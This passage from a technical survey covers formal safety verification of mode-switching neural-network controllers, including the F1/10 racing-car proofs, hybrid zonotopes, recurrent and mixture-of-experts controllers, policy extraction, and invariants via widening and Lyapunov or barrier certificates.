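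If the predictor can mistake the start of a right turn for a straight, the analysis includes runs in which the car steers as if it were on a straight. Condition 2 requires these runs to reach the post-region safely too. The proof therefore succeeds if every mistake that can occur is harmless from the states in which it occurs, and it doesn't require the predictor to have a minimum accuracy.

The written argument has a gap, however, because the theorem treats the command as a function of the current scan alone, while the controller also stores its previous mode. A car may enter a left turn with "120-degree right" still in memory, for example. Condition 2 must hold for every stored mode with which a car could enter the segment. Ivanov and colleagues include the controller's memory in the automaton they verify, but they don't state which values they allow at the entrance, and the claim about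 arbitrary tracks depends on this.

### Finding the regions by simulation

Choosing the regions by hand is difficult. A pre-region must be large enough to contain every post-region that can lead into it, but a larger pre-region makes condition 2 harder to prove. Ivanov and colleagues use an algorithm that guesses boxes from simulated runs, which provide two kinds of evidence:

- **Unsafe examples** are starting states from which the car crashed. A pre-region must exclude them.
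- **Implication examples** are pairs of states in which the first leads to the second. If the first state is in its box, the second must be in the box for the place where the car ends up.

The algorithm starts with the smallest boxes allowed. If an implication example has its first state inside a box and its second state outside the corresponding box, the algorithm enlarges the corresponding box just enough to include the second state. This may bring the first state of another example into a box, so the process repeats until the boxes are consistent with all the examples. The algorithm fails if a box would have to contain an unsafe example or exceed a preset limit.

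Suppose cars enter a turn between 0.78 and 0.80 metres from the left wall, and one leaves it at 0.76 metres. The turn's post-region must grow to include 0.76, and all five pre-regions must then grow too, because any kind of segment may follow. New simulations start from random states in the larger boxes, and any that contradict the boxes become further examples.

The boxes are only candidates until Verisig has checked them, so a wrong guess wastes computing time but can't lead to a false proof. Ivanov and colleagues needed three or four attempts, and after each failure they changed the rewards for training the steering networks and started again.

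The algorithm found the same pre-region for all five kinds of segment:

| Quantity | Range |
|---|---|
| Distance from the left wall | 0.75 to 0.83 m |
| Distance past the entrance | 0 to 0.24 m |
| Heading, relative to straight ahead | 0.0042 radians right to 0.002 left |
| Speed | exactly 2.4 m/s |

The distance past the entrance accounts for the delay between scans. At 2.4 metres per second, the car can travel 24 centimetres into a new segment before the controller next reads the LiDAR.

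Condition 4 is easy to check for the 90-degree right turn. The turn's post-region has y between 5.67 and 5.75 metres, and after the turn the car's left wall is at y = 6.5 metres. The car is therefore 0.75 to 0.83 metres from that wall, which is the range in the table.

### What the proof took to compute

The regions in the final proof were slightly larger, to allow for approximation errors. Ivanov and colleagues cut each turn's pre-region into half-centimetre squares, which gave 1,000 instances per turn. The table shows averages per instance. A branch is one of the separate sets that the analysis has to follow when a set splits.

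| Segment | Instances | Branches | Hours | Hours spent on networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90-degree right | 1,000 | 8.22 | 5.80 | 0.31 |
| 90-degree left | 1,000 | 6.77 | 7.08 | 0.35 |
| 120-degree right | 1,000 | 12.17 | 12.22 | 0.58 |
| 120-degree left | 1,000 | 14.62 | 11.41 | 0.53 |
| Straight, initial part | 20 | 1.35 | 0.93 | 0.04 |
| Straight, repeating part | 1 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.002 |

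The verification times for the four turns add up to about 36,500 hours. On the 80-core machine that Ivanov and colleagues used, this would take at least 19 days if each instance occupied one core. The worst instances had more than 70 branches and took over 60 hours.

Some of the branches come from the LiDAR rays rather than from choosing a mode. A ray near a corner may hit either of two walls, depending on the car's exact position, and each wall needs a different formula for the distance. The sharp turns have a larger open space, so more rays can reach more than one wall. Sharp turns also need stronger steering, which makes the commands more sensitive to small differences between scans.

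The networks account for about 5% of the verification time, the same share as for the tool NNV in the ACAS Xu comparison. Nearly all the rest is spent tracking the car's motion and the LiDAR readings.

Ivanov and colleagues repeated the analysis for a car that switches segments exactly when the controller reads the LiDAR, so that the distance past the entrance is always 0. Each turn then needed only 20 instances:

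| Segment, without sampling delay | Instances | Branches | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90-degree right | 20 | 2.30 | 2.18 |
| 90-degree left | 20 | 1.95 | 2.38 |
| 120-degree right | 20 | 3.45 | 2.97 |
| 120-degree left | 20 | 2.15 | 2.87 |

The computation for these four turns takes 208 hours in total, about 175 times less than before. A delay of up to a tenth of a second therefore accounts for over 99% of the earlier computation.

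Perception makes an even larger difference to verification time. A second version of the controller receives the car's true position, heading and segment, so it needs neither the LiDAR nor the mode predictor. Verifying its 90-degree right turn took under two hours (24 instances of about four minutes each), compared with 5,800 hours for the LiDAR version. This was for a pre-region 30 centimetres wide, with the sampling delay included. The comparison doesn't show how much of the difference is due to mode prediction, because the second version also removes the LiDAR and uses smaller steering networks.

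### Straights of any length

Each turn has a fixed length, so its proof only has to cover a limited time, but a straight can be arbitrarily long. It turned out to be difficult to find a range of offsets and headings that the car never leaves on a straight. For example, a range might allow distances of up to 0.85 metres from the left wall and headings of up to 0.005 radians to the right. A car at both limits leaves this range as soon as it moves, although the controller soon steers it back.

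Ivanov and colleagues instead use a recurrent set, a smaller range to which the car keeps returning. The argument has two steps:

1. From every state in the pre-region, the car safely reaches the recurrent set before it could get to the end of the shortest straight allowed.
2. From every state in the recurrent set, the car returns to it after a limited time. In the meantime, it moves forward by at least some minimum distance and stays within the offsets, headings and speeds of the post-region.

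The car may leave the recurrent set between visits, but it never leaves the wider range. The car will therefore be in the post-region whenever the straight ends. The minimum distance ensures that the car eventually reaches the end of the straight.

Step 2 has to be proved for only one position along the track, because the LiDAR readings on a straight don't depend on how far the car has travelled. The proof needed a single instance, which took less than three minutes.

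### What the proof doesn't cover

The verified pre-region is very narrow. The track is 1.5 metres wide, and the safety condition requires the car's centre to stay at least 15 centimetres from each wall, which leaves 1.2 metres. The pre-region covers only 8 centimetres of this, and its headings span about a third of a degree. If a bump pushes the car outside this region, the car may still be safe, but the proof no longer applies.

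Another limitation is that the inferred region fixes the speed at exactly 2.4 metres per second. According to the equations, a car that starts from rest approaches this speed but never reaches it, so it never enters the region. A proof for real races would need to allow a range of speeds, which would add another dimension to split.

The simulated world is also much simpler than the real one. The tyres never slip, the throttle is constant, and each LiDAR reading is the exact distance to a perfectly flat wall. A real scan may contain noise or miss a wall altogether, which might cause the predictor to make mistakes that the proof does not cover. The proof also applies only to corridors of the modelled width, with no other cars or obstacles.

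### Other ways to combine verified controllers

The F1/10 car doesn't choose the order of its segments, but in other tasks a planner can, which makes the proof easier. *Verified Compositions of Neural Network Controllers for Temporal Logic Control Objectives* (Wang, Kalluraya and Kantaros, 2022) studies a simulated drone with a separate network for flying to each of several regions. The task is a formula in temporal logic, a language for requirements such as "avoid region 2 until you have visited region 1". A search tries different sequences of networks, and the analysis uses the reachable set at the end of one network's run as the initial set for the next.

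In one task, the drone had to visit two regions in either order while avoiding two obstacles. The search found a sequence that works from every initial state and runs each network for three control steps. In another task, the drone had to reach region 1 before region 2, but the computed sets passed through region 2 first, so there was no proof that it would.

This method doesn't need pre-regions that fit every possible successor, but each proof covers only one sequence, and approximation errors carry over from one network to the next. Wang and colleagues also assume linear motion in discrete steps and give the networks the true state, so there is no mode predictor that could be wrong.

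#### Random disturbances

*Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2023) allows nonlinear motion with random disturbances. For each sub-task, its method trains a network together with a certificate, a function V that assigns a nonnegative number to every state. V starts at 1 or less and is at least some λ > 1 in every unsafe state. Until the system reaches its target, V decreases on average by at least a fixed amount at each step.

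Since V tends to fall, the probability that it ever climbs from 1 to λ is at most 1/λ. With λ = 20, the system reaches its target safely with probability at least 95%. These probabilities multiply over a sequence of sub-tasks, so five sub-tasks at 95% each give a guarantee of about 77%, and fifty give less than 8%. Žikelić and colleagues prove a tighter bound for each sub-task to slow this decline, and test the method on a navigation task with nine rooms.

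The F1/10 proof has no such decline, because it shows that every run is safe. But it achieves this by excluding disturbances altogether.

*VeRecycle* (2025) reuses such certificates when the system's motion changes in part of the state space, for instance because one room now has a slippery floor. It computes a new guaranteed probability for each sub-task from the existing certificate, without retraining the networks.

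#### Perception measured from data

*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* again studies the F1/10 car on tracks whose segments can come in any order. It uses simulated scans to measure how often the perception network reports each possible position and heading when the car is in a given state, rather than analysing the network's weights. The car moves on a grid of 15 by 17 positions with eight headings, so the result is a finite table of probabilities that a standard tool can analyse. An error means hitting a wall or failing to finish a segment within 30 steps.

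The chain of proofs has a probabilistic counterpart. Here the pre-region is a set of probability distributions over the car's states. Suppose that after any segment, the cars that haven't failed still have a distribution in this set, and that each segment causes an error with probability at most ε. The probability of an error within k segments is then at most

1 − (1 − ε)^k.

For tracks with all the segment types, the smallest ε the search found was 0.74, which gives a bound of 93% after two segments. Without left turns, ε was 0.13, which gives a bound of 75% after ten segments. On straights alone, ε was 0.

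These bounds are much higher than the actual risk in the model. For a car that starts in the middle of the track, facing forward, at least 90% of the time, an exact calculation gives an error probability of at most 34% for four left turns and 7% for four right turns. Watson and colleagues, who carried out the study, warn that even the exact figures come from a highly simplified model of the car.

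The analysis took about six minutes to prepare for all three segment types, compared with tens of thousands of hours for the proof by Ivanov and colleagues. But it treats measured frequencies as true probabilities. It also relies on an oracle to supply the segment type, so it leaves out the mistakes in mode prediction that the earlier proof covers.

| Study | What the controller receives | Order of sub-tasks | Motion | Guarantee |
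|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ivanov and colleagues | LiDAR scan | Any | Nonlinear, continuous time | Every run is safe |
| Wang and colleagues | True state | Chosen by a search | Linear, discrete time | Every run is safe for one sequence |
| Žikelić and colleagues | True state | Chosen by a planner | Nonlinear, discrete time, with random disturbances | Minimum probability of success |
| *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* | LiDAR scan and true segment type | Any | Moves on a grid | Maximum probability of error |

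*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) keeps the continuous car model and the 21 LiDAR rays, but replaces exact analysis of the perception system with statistical bounds on its error. The bounds depend on the car's state, since perception may be much less accurate in some places. A network estimates the car's distance from a reference path, and a particle filter refines the result by combining estimates over time. The filter is necessary because a small change in the car's position can change the scan dramatically. The case study covers a single turn, so the controller never has to choose a mode.

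## Modes inside a single network

The F1/10 controller stores its mode in a variable, so an analysis can label each set of states with that variable's value. Many learned controllers have no such variable. A ReLU network uses a different linear formula for each activation pattern, so every pattern is formally a mode. A recurrent network can carry a mode in its memory from one control step to the next, and a gated network blends several sub-controllers in changing proportions.

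### Noise terms with only two values

There are usually too many activation patterns to keep a separate set for each. A hybrid zonotope stores the whole collection of sets as one object. It adds binary terms β to the ordinary noise terms ε of a zonotope, together with linear equations that the terms must satisfy:

x = c + Gε + Hβ, where Aε + Bβ = d.

Each ε can take any value between −1 and 1, and each β is either −1 or 1. Fixing all the binary terms gives one convex piece, so p binary terms can describe up to 2^p pieces. *Hybrid zonotopes* (2021) introduced this description for plants that combine continuous motion with discrete switches.

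The vehicle from the barrier example needs only one term of each kind. Its old offset x and new offset x′ form two separate segments, and any convex set that contains both also contains a collision. The hybrid zonotope

x = ε/2 + β/2

x′ = ε/4 + 5β/4

represents the segments without filling the gap. If β = 1, x is in [0, 1] and x′ is in [1, 1.5], as in mode R. If β = −1, the result is the mirror image, as in mode L.

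*Hybrid Zonotopes Exactly Represent ReLU Neural Networks* (Ortiz, Vellucci and colleagues, 2023) builds the graph of a ReLU from three copies of a parallelogram. The graph runs along two edges of the first copy. The second copy touches the first only along the flat part of the graph, and the third only along the sloping part. A binary term selects the second or third copy, and the equations require each point to lie in both the selected copy and the first one, which leaves only the graph.

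Each ReLU adds four noise terms, one binary term and three equations, one of which connects it to the previous layer. A network with 300 ReLUs therefore needs 300 binary terms, whereas an exact analysis with star sets may have to double the number of sets at every uncertain ReLU.

The underlying problem is still hard with the compact description, because the splitting is only postponed until the solver runs. Finding the range of a variable, or checking whether the set overlaps an unsafe region, requires solving a mixed-integer linear program, a linear program in which some variables can take only discrete values. Solvers use branch and bound, and in the worst case they try exponentially many combinations of those values.

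In the examples of Ortiz and colleagues, very few combinations satisfy the equations:

| Example | Binary terms | Conceivable combinations | Combinations that occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network approximating cos x₁ + sin x₂ | 40 | about 1.1 trillion | 829 |
| Controller for a double integrator, any state | 12 | 4,096 | 32 |
| Same controller, five steps from a small initial set | 60 | about 10¹⁸ | 8 |

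The eight combinations in the last row are eight sequences of linear control laws. Because the hybrid zonotope links each later state to its initial state, Ortiz and colleagues can divide the initial square into the regions that follow each sequence. This resembles trace partitioning, except that the labels come from the network's weights. They judge from a plot that every initial state reaches the goal, and explain how a mixed-integer program could confirm it. They give no running times. The controller is very small, with 12 ReLUs, and each further control step adds another 12 binary terms.

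Activation patterns are also much finer than what most people would call modes. This controller has 32 linear formulas, but its only evident behaviour is to bring the system to rest. The binary terms distinguish all the patterns but do not show which differences matter for safety.

### Modes in a recurrent network's memory

A recurrent network has a hidden state h, which it updates at every step from its previous value and the new input. For a single layer of ReLUs, the update is

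h_t = max(0, W·h_{t−1} + V·x_t + b).

A small example shows how such a network can remember a mode. Let clip(z) = max(0, z) − max(0, z − 1), which limits z to the range from 0 to 1, and let

h_t = clip(2h_{t−1} − ½ + s_t),

where s is a signal that the network computes from its sensors. A signal of 1.5 or more sets h to 1, and a signal of −1.5 or less sets it to 0. If the signal stays between −0.5 and 0.5, then 0 remains 0 and 1 remains 1. The value of h therefore records the last strong signal, and the rest of the network can use it to choose between two behaviours.

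An analysis has to include h in the state of the loop, as Clavière and colleagues include the current command. If it joins the cases h = 0 and h = 1, it gets the interval [0, 1] and loses the distinction between the modes. Partitioning at h = ½ preserves the distinction here, but in a trained network the mode may be spread over many hidden units, so it is hard to know where to partition.

The simplest way to analyse a recurrent network is to unroll it into a long feedforward network, with one copy of the original for each time step. Ordinary tools can handle the unrolled network, but eight hidden units over 100 steps become 800 ReLUs, and approximation error accumulates from one copy to the next.

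This error can grow quickly, as in the memory example. Suppose s = 0 and h starts anywhere in [0, 1]. Interval analysis bounds the two ReLUs in clip separately, which gives [−0.5, 1.5] after one step, [−1.5, 2.5] after two and [−3.5, 4.5] after three. The width doubles at every step and reaches 1,024 after ten, although the real value never leaves [0, 1]. An abstract transformer that treats the two ReLUs as a unit returns [0, 1] at every step.

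Some of the growth can be real. If h starts in [0.4, 0.6], its true range becomes [0.3, 0.7], then [0.1, 0.9], then [0, 1]. If it starts in [0, 0.1], it is exactly 0 one step later. Small differences in h vanish while the network is firmly in one mode and grow when it is close to switching, so even a tight analysis can end up with a range that includes both modes.

#### Reachability for recurrent loops

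In *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026), Yuhao Zhang and Xiangru Xu use hybrid zonotopes to avoid building the unrolled network. They write that an earlier alternative, invariant inference, replaces the recurrent network with a smaller feedforward approximation, whose errors can accumulate until the result is inconclusive. They add that earlier methods based on star sets covered only forward analysis of isolated networks.

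The method computes a set of pairs (x₁, x_t), each consisting of an initial state and the state it leads to at time t. Restricting x₁ to the initial set gives the forward reachable set, and restricting x_t to an unsafe region gives the initial states that lead there. The hidden states at successive times share the same noise terms, so the method never combines hidden states from different runs.

Only ReLUs whose input has an uncertain sign need a binary term. The user can limit the number of binary terms. The method then represents the ReLUs with the largest triangles exactly and replaces the others with their triangles. Raising the limit never makes the computed set larger.

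The main example is a pair of carts connected by springs and dampers, with two positions, two velocities and two forces. A recurrent network with eight hidden units imitates the controller, and another with four imitates the carts. The analysis covers five points in time, 0.1 seconds apart. At the last point, nine ReLUs are uncertain, so nine binary terms give the exact reachable set. Using only two terms gives a larger set that still contains the exact one. A backward analysis finds initial states that lead to a chosen unsafe region, together with the complete unsafe runs. Zhang and Xu report no running times.

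The number of binary terms still grows, from three at the second time point to nine at the fifth, so the method retains the growth that makes unrolling difficult. The results also concern a learned model of the carts, with no bound on how far it deviates from the real carts. As written, the model receives the forces but not the carts' current state, and its memory starts at zero, so the initial state affects its first prediction only through the forces. The controller's memory also starts at zero. A proof about a controller already in some mode would have to start from every hidden state that can occur.

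### Blending sub-controllers

A gated controller, or mixture of experts, runs several sub-controllers (the experts) and averages their commands. A gating network gives each expert a score γᵢ and converts the scores into weights with the softmax function:

wᵢ = exp(γᵢ) / (exp(γ₁) + … + exp(γₘ)).

The weights are positive and sum to 1. *Generalist AI Control* (2026) describes a controller of this kind, in which each expert outputs a sequence of future commands and the controller averages the sequences.

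An analysis that bounds each blending weight separately drops the constraint that the weights sum to 1. If two experts output 1 and 2, every blend lies in [1, 2], but treating the weights as independent values in [0, 1] gives a range of [0, 3]. Substituting w₂ = 1 − w₁ turns the blend into 2 − w₁ and restores the exact range.

With more experts, the analysis can find the highest possible blend by setting every weight to its lower bound, then giving the rest of the total weight of 1 to the experts with the highest outputs first, up to their upper bounds. For example, suppose two experts output 1 and 2, with w₁ in [0.6, 0.8] and w₂ in [0.2, 0.4]. The lower bounds add up to 0.8, and giving the remaining 0.2 to the second expert produces the maximum of 1.4. Giving it to the first expert produces the minimum of 1.2. Treating the weights as independent would give the wider range [1, 1.6].

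The weights also need tight bounds. In the earlier example with scores x + 3 and x + 2, for x in [−1, 1], w₁ is always about 0.73, but bounding the two scores separately only limits it to between 0.27 and 0.95. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) solves the same problem for attention weights, which also come from a softmax, by tracking the differences between scores.

*Optimizing Robustness and Accuracy in Mixture of Experts* (2025) bounds the change in each expert's weight separately when it certifies image classifiers. If two experts both give the correct class a confidence of 0.9, moving 0.1 of the weight from one to the other does not change the combined confidence, but the separate bounds allow a change of 0.18.

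#### Soft blending and hard selection

Blending can be unsafe even if every expert is safe. In the vehicle example, suppose one expert adds 1 to x/2, as in mode R, and the other subtracts 1, as in mode L. If the gate gives them equal weight at x = 0, the commands cancel and the vehicle moves to offset 0, in the middle of the barrier. A sharper gate shrinks the range of offsets from which the vehicle hits the barrier but can't eliminate it, because the weights change continuously from favouring one expert to favouring the other.

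Hard selection uses only the expert with the highest score, so the vehicle always gets a full command to one side. It also makes the gate easier to analyse, because the highest score always has the highest weight. The signs of the score differences are therefore enough to identify the selected expert, and the analysis never has to bound an exponential. However, hard selection brings back the mode boundary and cells in which more than one expert is possible.

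*Robust Exploration in Directed Controller Synthesis via Reinforcement Learning with Soft Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) favours soft blending, arguing that one wrong hard selection can cause an irreversible failure. But its method averages the probabilities that the experts assign to a list of possible actions. The final action is still a single item from the list, so two opposite commands can't cancel out. The safety of soft blending therefore depends on whether the controller averages commands or probabilities.

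No closed-loop safety proof from 2025 or 2026 appears to cover a trained control policy with a gating network and several experts. The closest result is Xie and Alanwar's method for enclosing a smooth gate between two modes. *CertMoE* (2026) accounts for uncertain routing between experts, but in language models instead of control loops.

### Extracting a program with explicit modes

Network size is another obstacle. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) puts the practical limit for reachability analysis with network verifiers at hundreds of neurons, while the planners it studies have millions. It leaves the planner unverified and proves the safety of a small controller that tracks the planner's proposed path. Another approach, called extraction, is to train a simpler program to imitate the network and then verify that program.

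Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, extract decision trees with an algorithm called VIPER. Each inner node of a tree compares one state variable with a threshold, and each leaf gives an action. VIPER repeats four steps:

1. Run the current tree and record the states it visits. (The first round uses the network.)
2. Label each state with the network's action.
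3. Draw a training set from all the states so far, favouring those where the wrong action would be most costly.
4. Train a new tree on this set.

Training the tree only on the network's own runs would leave out the states that the tree reaches through its mistakes. The weighting in step 3 keeps the trees small. On the video game Pong, VIPER needed a tree of 769 nodes for a perfect score, while the same method without weighting needed 7,967.

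Bastani and colleagues then used Z3, a solver for logical formulas, to verify a 31-node tree for a simplified Pong with a wall in place of the opponent. The proof shows that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps, so the paddle never misses. The first attempt failed because the paddle could oscillate and miss a ball that started near the edge. Either adding one node to the tree or lengthening the paddle fixed this. Each verification took less than five seconds.

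It took 1.5 seconds to prove that a three-node tree keeps a pole balanced on a cart for ten time steps. The proof uses a linear approximation of the cart's motion and doesn't bound the approximation's error.

#### What a proof about the tree implies for the network

In simplified Pong, the original network correctly handled the case where the tree failed, but Bastani and colleagues note that they can't know whether the network fails in others. They also prove a theorem about how well an imitator performs, but it doesn't cover VIPER's trees because it requires a convex training loss, which decision trees don't have. Even where the theorem applies, it limits only how much worse the imitator performs than the network on average over runs. The imitator can still act very differently in individual states, and a mistake in one state can be enough to cause a collision.

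A proof about the extracted program covers the original network only if their difference is bounded. Let N be the network and T the tree, and suppose that

|N(x) − T(x)| ≤ δ

for every state x in the sets that the analysis computes. The analysis can then replace the command T(x) with T(x) + e, where e is any error between −δ and δ. If this loop is safe, so is the loop with the original network.

For the vehicle, a tree with the single test x ≥ 0 can output the command 1 when the test holds and −1 otherwise, which the plant adds to x/2. The tree is provably safe, even with errors of up to 0.2. But the ReLU network it imitates is continuous, so near x = 0 the network must differ from the tree by at least 1. If the network matches the tree to within 0.2 at offsets −1 and 1, it sends vehicles at those offsets to opposite sides of the barrier, and a vehicle starting at some offset between them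 must collide with it.

A verifier can check the difference between the tree and the network one leaf at a time, because each leaf covers a box of states and has a fixed action. A tree with 31 nodes has 16 leaves, so this takes 16 checks, each on a single run of the network. Wherever the network might choose a different action from the tree, the analysis of the loop has to allow for both actions. Alternatively, the tree can replace the network as the controller, as Bastani and colleagues propose. The proof then applies directly, but the tree has to perform well enough by itself. On a simulated running robot, a tree with 9,757 nodes scored 4,014, compared with 4,189 for the network.

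#### Slanted boundaries and state machines

Ordinary decision trees approximate a diagonal mode boundary with a staircase. *MoËT* (Vasic, Petrovic and colleagues, 2019) adds a gate that chooses among several trees and can divide the states along any straight line. On a grid where the best action changes at the diagonal, the ordinary tree trained by VIPER grew from 9 nodes to 21 as the grid grew from 5 × 5 to 10 × 10, while the gated version always needed three nodes. With hard selection, where the gate picks one tree for each state, the policy becomes a logical formula that Z3 can check. Vasic and colleagues leave verification of the soft version to future work.

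Decision trees have no memory, so they can't represent a controller whose action depends on what happened earlier. In *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies That Inductively Generalize*, Inala, Bastani and colleagues (2020) learn state machines instead. Each mode has a simple command, such as a constant speed and steering angle, and readable conditions determine when the mode changes.

One of their machines drives a car out of a tight parking space. It drives forward and left until the gap to the car in front is at most 0.31, then backward and right until the gap behind is at most 0.33. It alternates between these two modes until there is room to leave, then straightens the car in a third mode. The machine also works in tighter spaces than those used for training, because it can repeat the manoeuvre as many times as needed.

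The teacher in this method is an optimiser rather than a neural network, so there is no original network for a proof to cover. The optimiser plans a separate sequence of commands for each starting state. It adjusts these plans to resemble what the state machine can do, while the state machine is trained to imitate them.

Inala and colleagues measured safety on 1,000 simulated runs per task but did not prove it. In four of six tasks, every run under unfamiliar conditions was safe and reached the goal, but some runs of the two quadcopter tasks ended in collisions. A safety proof should be much easier to attempt for the machine than for a neural network, because the machine's modes and switching conditions directly fit the definition of a hybrid automaton.

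The machines had at most four modes. *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies* (2021) points out that their complexity can grow with the square of the number of modes. Four modes allow 12 transitions between different modes, and 20 allow 380. *Program Machine Policy* (2023) makes each mode more capable by replacing its simple command with a readable program. Inala and colleagues suggest using small neural networks in the commands and switching conditions, but the proof would then have to handle learned branch conditions again.

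## Proofs that hold without a time limit

A controller that runs for hours needs an invariant that contains the starting states, because a proof about its first 500 control steps doesn't cover the rest of the run. Abstract interpretation searches for an invariant by applying the transformer for one control step, joining the result to the current set, widening if necessary, and repeating until a step adds nothing new. The proof depends only on that last check, so widening can be crude without making the analysis unsound.

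### Widening and thresholds

After the first control step, every vehicle to the right of the barrier has an offset in [1, 1.5] and stays in mode R from then on. The next step gives [1.5, 1.75], so the join is [1, 1.75]. The round after that gives [1, 1.875]. After n control steps the upper end is 2 − 2⁻ⁿ, which approaches 2 but never reaches it, so in exact arithmetic the rounds never end. (In double precision they end after 53 steps, because the number rounds to 2. A controller that moved the vehicle more slowly would need far more.)

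The standard widening for intervals keeps any bound that hasn't moved since the last round and replaces any other with infinity. It turns [1, 1.5] and [1, 1.75] into [1, ∞). This set is an invariant because mode R maps it to [1.5, ∞), which lies inside it. The invariant proves that the vehicle never hits the barrier. But if the road ends at an offset of 2.5, the analysis falsely warns that the vehicle may leave the road.

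Narrowing is meant to recover precision lost to widening by applying the control step to the widened set and keeping the smaller result. It works well for a loop that starts a counter at 0 and adds 1 while the counter is below 10. Widening gives [0, ∞), but only values up to 9 pass the loop's test, so one more round gives [0, 10]. The vehicle's program has no test that limits the offset from above, and half of infinity plus 1 is still infinity, so narrowing recovers no precision there.

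Widening with thresholds moves an unstable bound to the next value on a list instead of to infinity. If 2 is on the list, the analysis tries the interval [1, 2]. Mode R maps this interval to [1.5, 2], which lies inside it, so [1, 2] is an invariant and the vehicle stays on the road.

The threshold doesn't have to be exact. Any t of at least 2 works, because then t/2 + 1 ≤ t. With the thresholds 1, 10 and 100, the analysis stops at [1, 10]. Narrowing can then improve this finite bound, lowering the upper end to 6, 4, 3, 2.5 and 2.25 in five rounds.

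The mirrored analysis for mode L gives [−2, −1]. Together, the two invariants prove that the vehicle never reaches the barrier or the road's edges. If the analysis joins the modes before checking for collisions, the smallest invariant interval it can find is [−2, 2], which contains the whole barrier.

An analyser can often get good thresholds from the program text, such as a speed limit of 30 or an array length of 100. In mode R, the number 2 comes from solving x = x/2 + 1. A trained network may contain thousands of weights, but usually none of them equals the offset at which the vehicle settles, because that offset depends on all the weights and on the plant. A limit on the network's output helps only a little, since it bounds the command and not the position.

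Simulation can supply candidates instead. An engineer can run the loop many times, take the largest offset, add a margin and use the analysis to check the result, much as Ivanov and colleagues guessed the regions for the F1/10 car.

### When no box is an invariant

Better thresholds don't help if the domain can't express any suitable invariant. Suppose that each control step rotates the state (x, y) by 45 degrees around the origin and reduces its distance from the origin by 20%. Every run spirals in to the origin. But one step turns a box with half-widths r and s into a tilted rectangle, and the smallest box around that rectangle has half-widths of about 0.57(r + s) in both directions. The sum of the half-widths therefore grows from r + s to about 1.13(r + s). No finite box except the origin itself contains all the states reached from it in one step, so the analysis keeps widening the bounds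 until they are infinite.

A disc around the origin is an invariant, because each step reduces x² + y² to 64% of its previous value. Control engineers often start by guessing such a function, called a certificate, instead of a set. They then verify its behaviour over one step, which proves a property of all future steps.

### Lyapunov and barrier functions

A Lyapunov function V certifies that a system settles at a target state x*. It is 0 at the target and positive everywhere else. If g(x) is the state one control step after x, V must also satisfy

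V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x)

for some κ between 0 and 1. With κ = 0.1, V falls below 0.003% of its starting value within 100 steps. Abate (2025), in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, points out that computer scientists prove termination in a similar way, with a ranking function that decreases at every step of a program and cannot decrease for ever.

The condition usually holds only near the target, in a region where V(x) < ρ. This region can have a complicated shape, while the verifier α,β-CROWN takes a box of states as its input. Demanding that V decrease throughout the box would often be too strict. In their tutorial on α,β-CROWN, Li and colleagues instead ask it to prove an either-or statement for every x in a box B:

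V(x) ≥ ρ, or both V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x) and g(x) is in B.

The first option exempts states outside the region. From any state inside the region, the next state has a lower V and is still in the box, so it is also in the region. The region is therefore an invariant, and every run that starts there converges to the target.

The same argument holds under small disturbances. If a disturbance can add at most v to V at each step, a state with V = ρ moves to a state where V is at most (1 − κ)ρ + v. The system therefore stays in the region V ≤ ρ if v ≤ κρ, although it may no longer settle exactly at the target.

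A barrier function h certifies safety without requiring the system to settle. It must satisfy three conditions:

- h(x) ≥ 0 in every starting state;
- h(x) < 0 in every unsafe state;
- if h(x) ≥ 0, then h(g(x)) ≥ 0.

The function h(x) = |x| − 1 is a valid certificate for the vehicle after its first control step. It is negative throughout the barrier, and if |x| ≥ 1, the next offset has absolute value |x|/2 + 1, which is at least 1.5. The set where h ≥ 0 has two separate pieces, one on each side of the barrier. A single certificate covers both, which intervals could do only with labels. The certificate is also valid for the holding mode H, which leaves |x| unchanged. A network with two ReLUs can compute h exactly.

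For plants that move continuously, the third condition concerns the rate of change of h. Li and colleagues require h to fall no faster than α·h, for some α > 0, so its decline must slow to zero as h approaches 0. This condition needs a derivative, which a ReLU network lacks at its corners. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) avoids derivatives by using a condition based on the Bouligand tangent cone. At each point on the set's edge, this cone contains the directions that lead into the set or along its edge, and the plant's motion must follow one of them.

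When a system has modes, the certificate can also consist of one function per mode, as in *HpC* (2025), a mathematical language for describing hybrid systems. The proof must then cover the switches too. If the system can switch from mode i to mode j in state x, and hᵢ(x) ≥ 0, then hⱼ must be nonnegative in the state after the switch.

### Stable modes, unstable system

Proving that every mode is stable doesn't prove that the controller is. Consider two modes that act on a state (x, y) through the matrices

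A₁ = [[0, 2], [0, 0]] and A₂ = [[0, 0], [2, 0]].

Mode 1 maps (x, y) to (2y, 0), and mode 2 maps it to (0, 2x). Either mode alone brings every state to (0, 0) in two steps. But if the controller alternates, starting with mode 2, the state (1, 0) moves to (0, 2) and then to (4, 0). The nonzero coordinate quadruples every two steps and exceeds a million after 20 steps.

A common Lyapunov function, a single V that decreases in every mode, rules out divergence whatever the order of the modes. No such function exists for A₁ and A₂, since the alternating run diverges. If the state determines the mode, V has to decrease in mode i only in states where mode i can run.

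A proof can use multiple Lyapunov functions, one Vᵢ for each mode i, which decreases while that mode is active. The proof must also show that switching doesn't undo this decrease. One sufficient condition is that the new mode's function is no larger than the old one's whenever the controller switches. A less strict condition requires only that each time mode i starts, Vᵢ is lower by some fixed proportion than the last time that mode started.

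For the two matrices, V₁ = x² + 5y² and V₂ = 5x² + y² each fall by at least 20% per step in their own mode. But on the alternating run from (1, 0), V₂ is 5 when mode 2 first starts and 80 when mode 2 starts again, so the proof correctly fails. *Stability Verification for Switched Systems using Neural Multiple Lyapunov Functions* (2026) uses neural networks as the functions Vᵢ, for systems whose state determines the mode.

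#### Minimum stays

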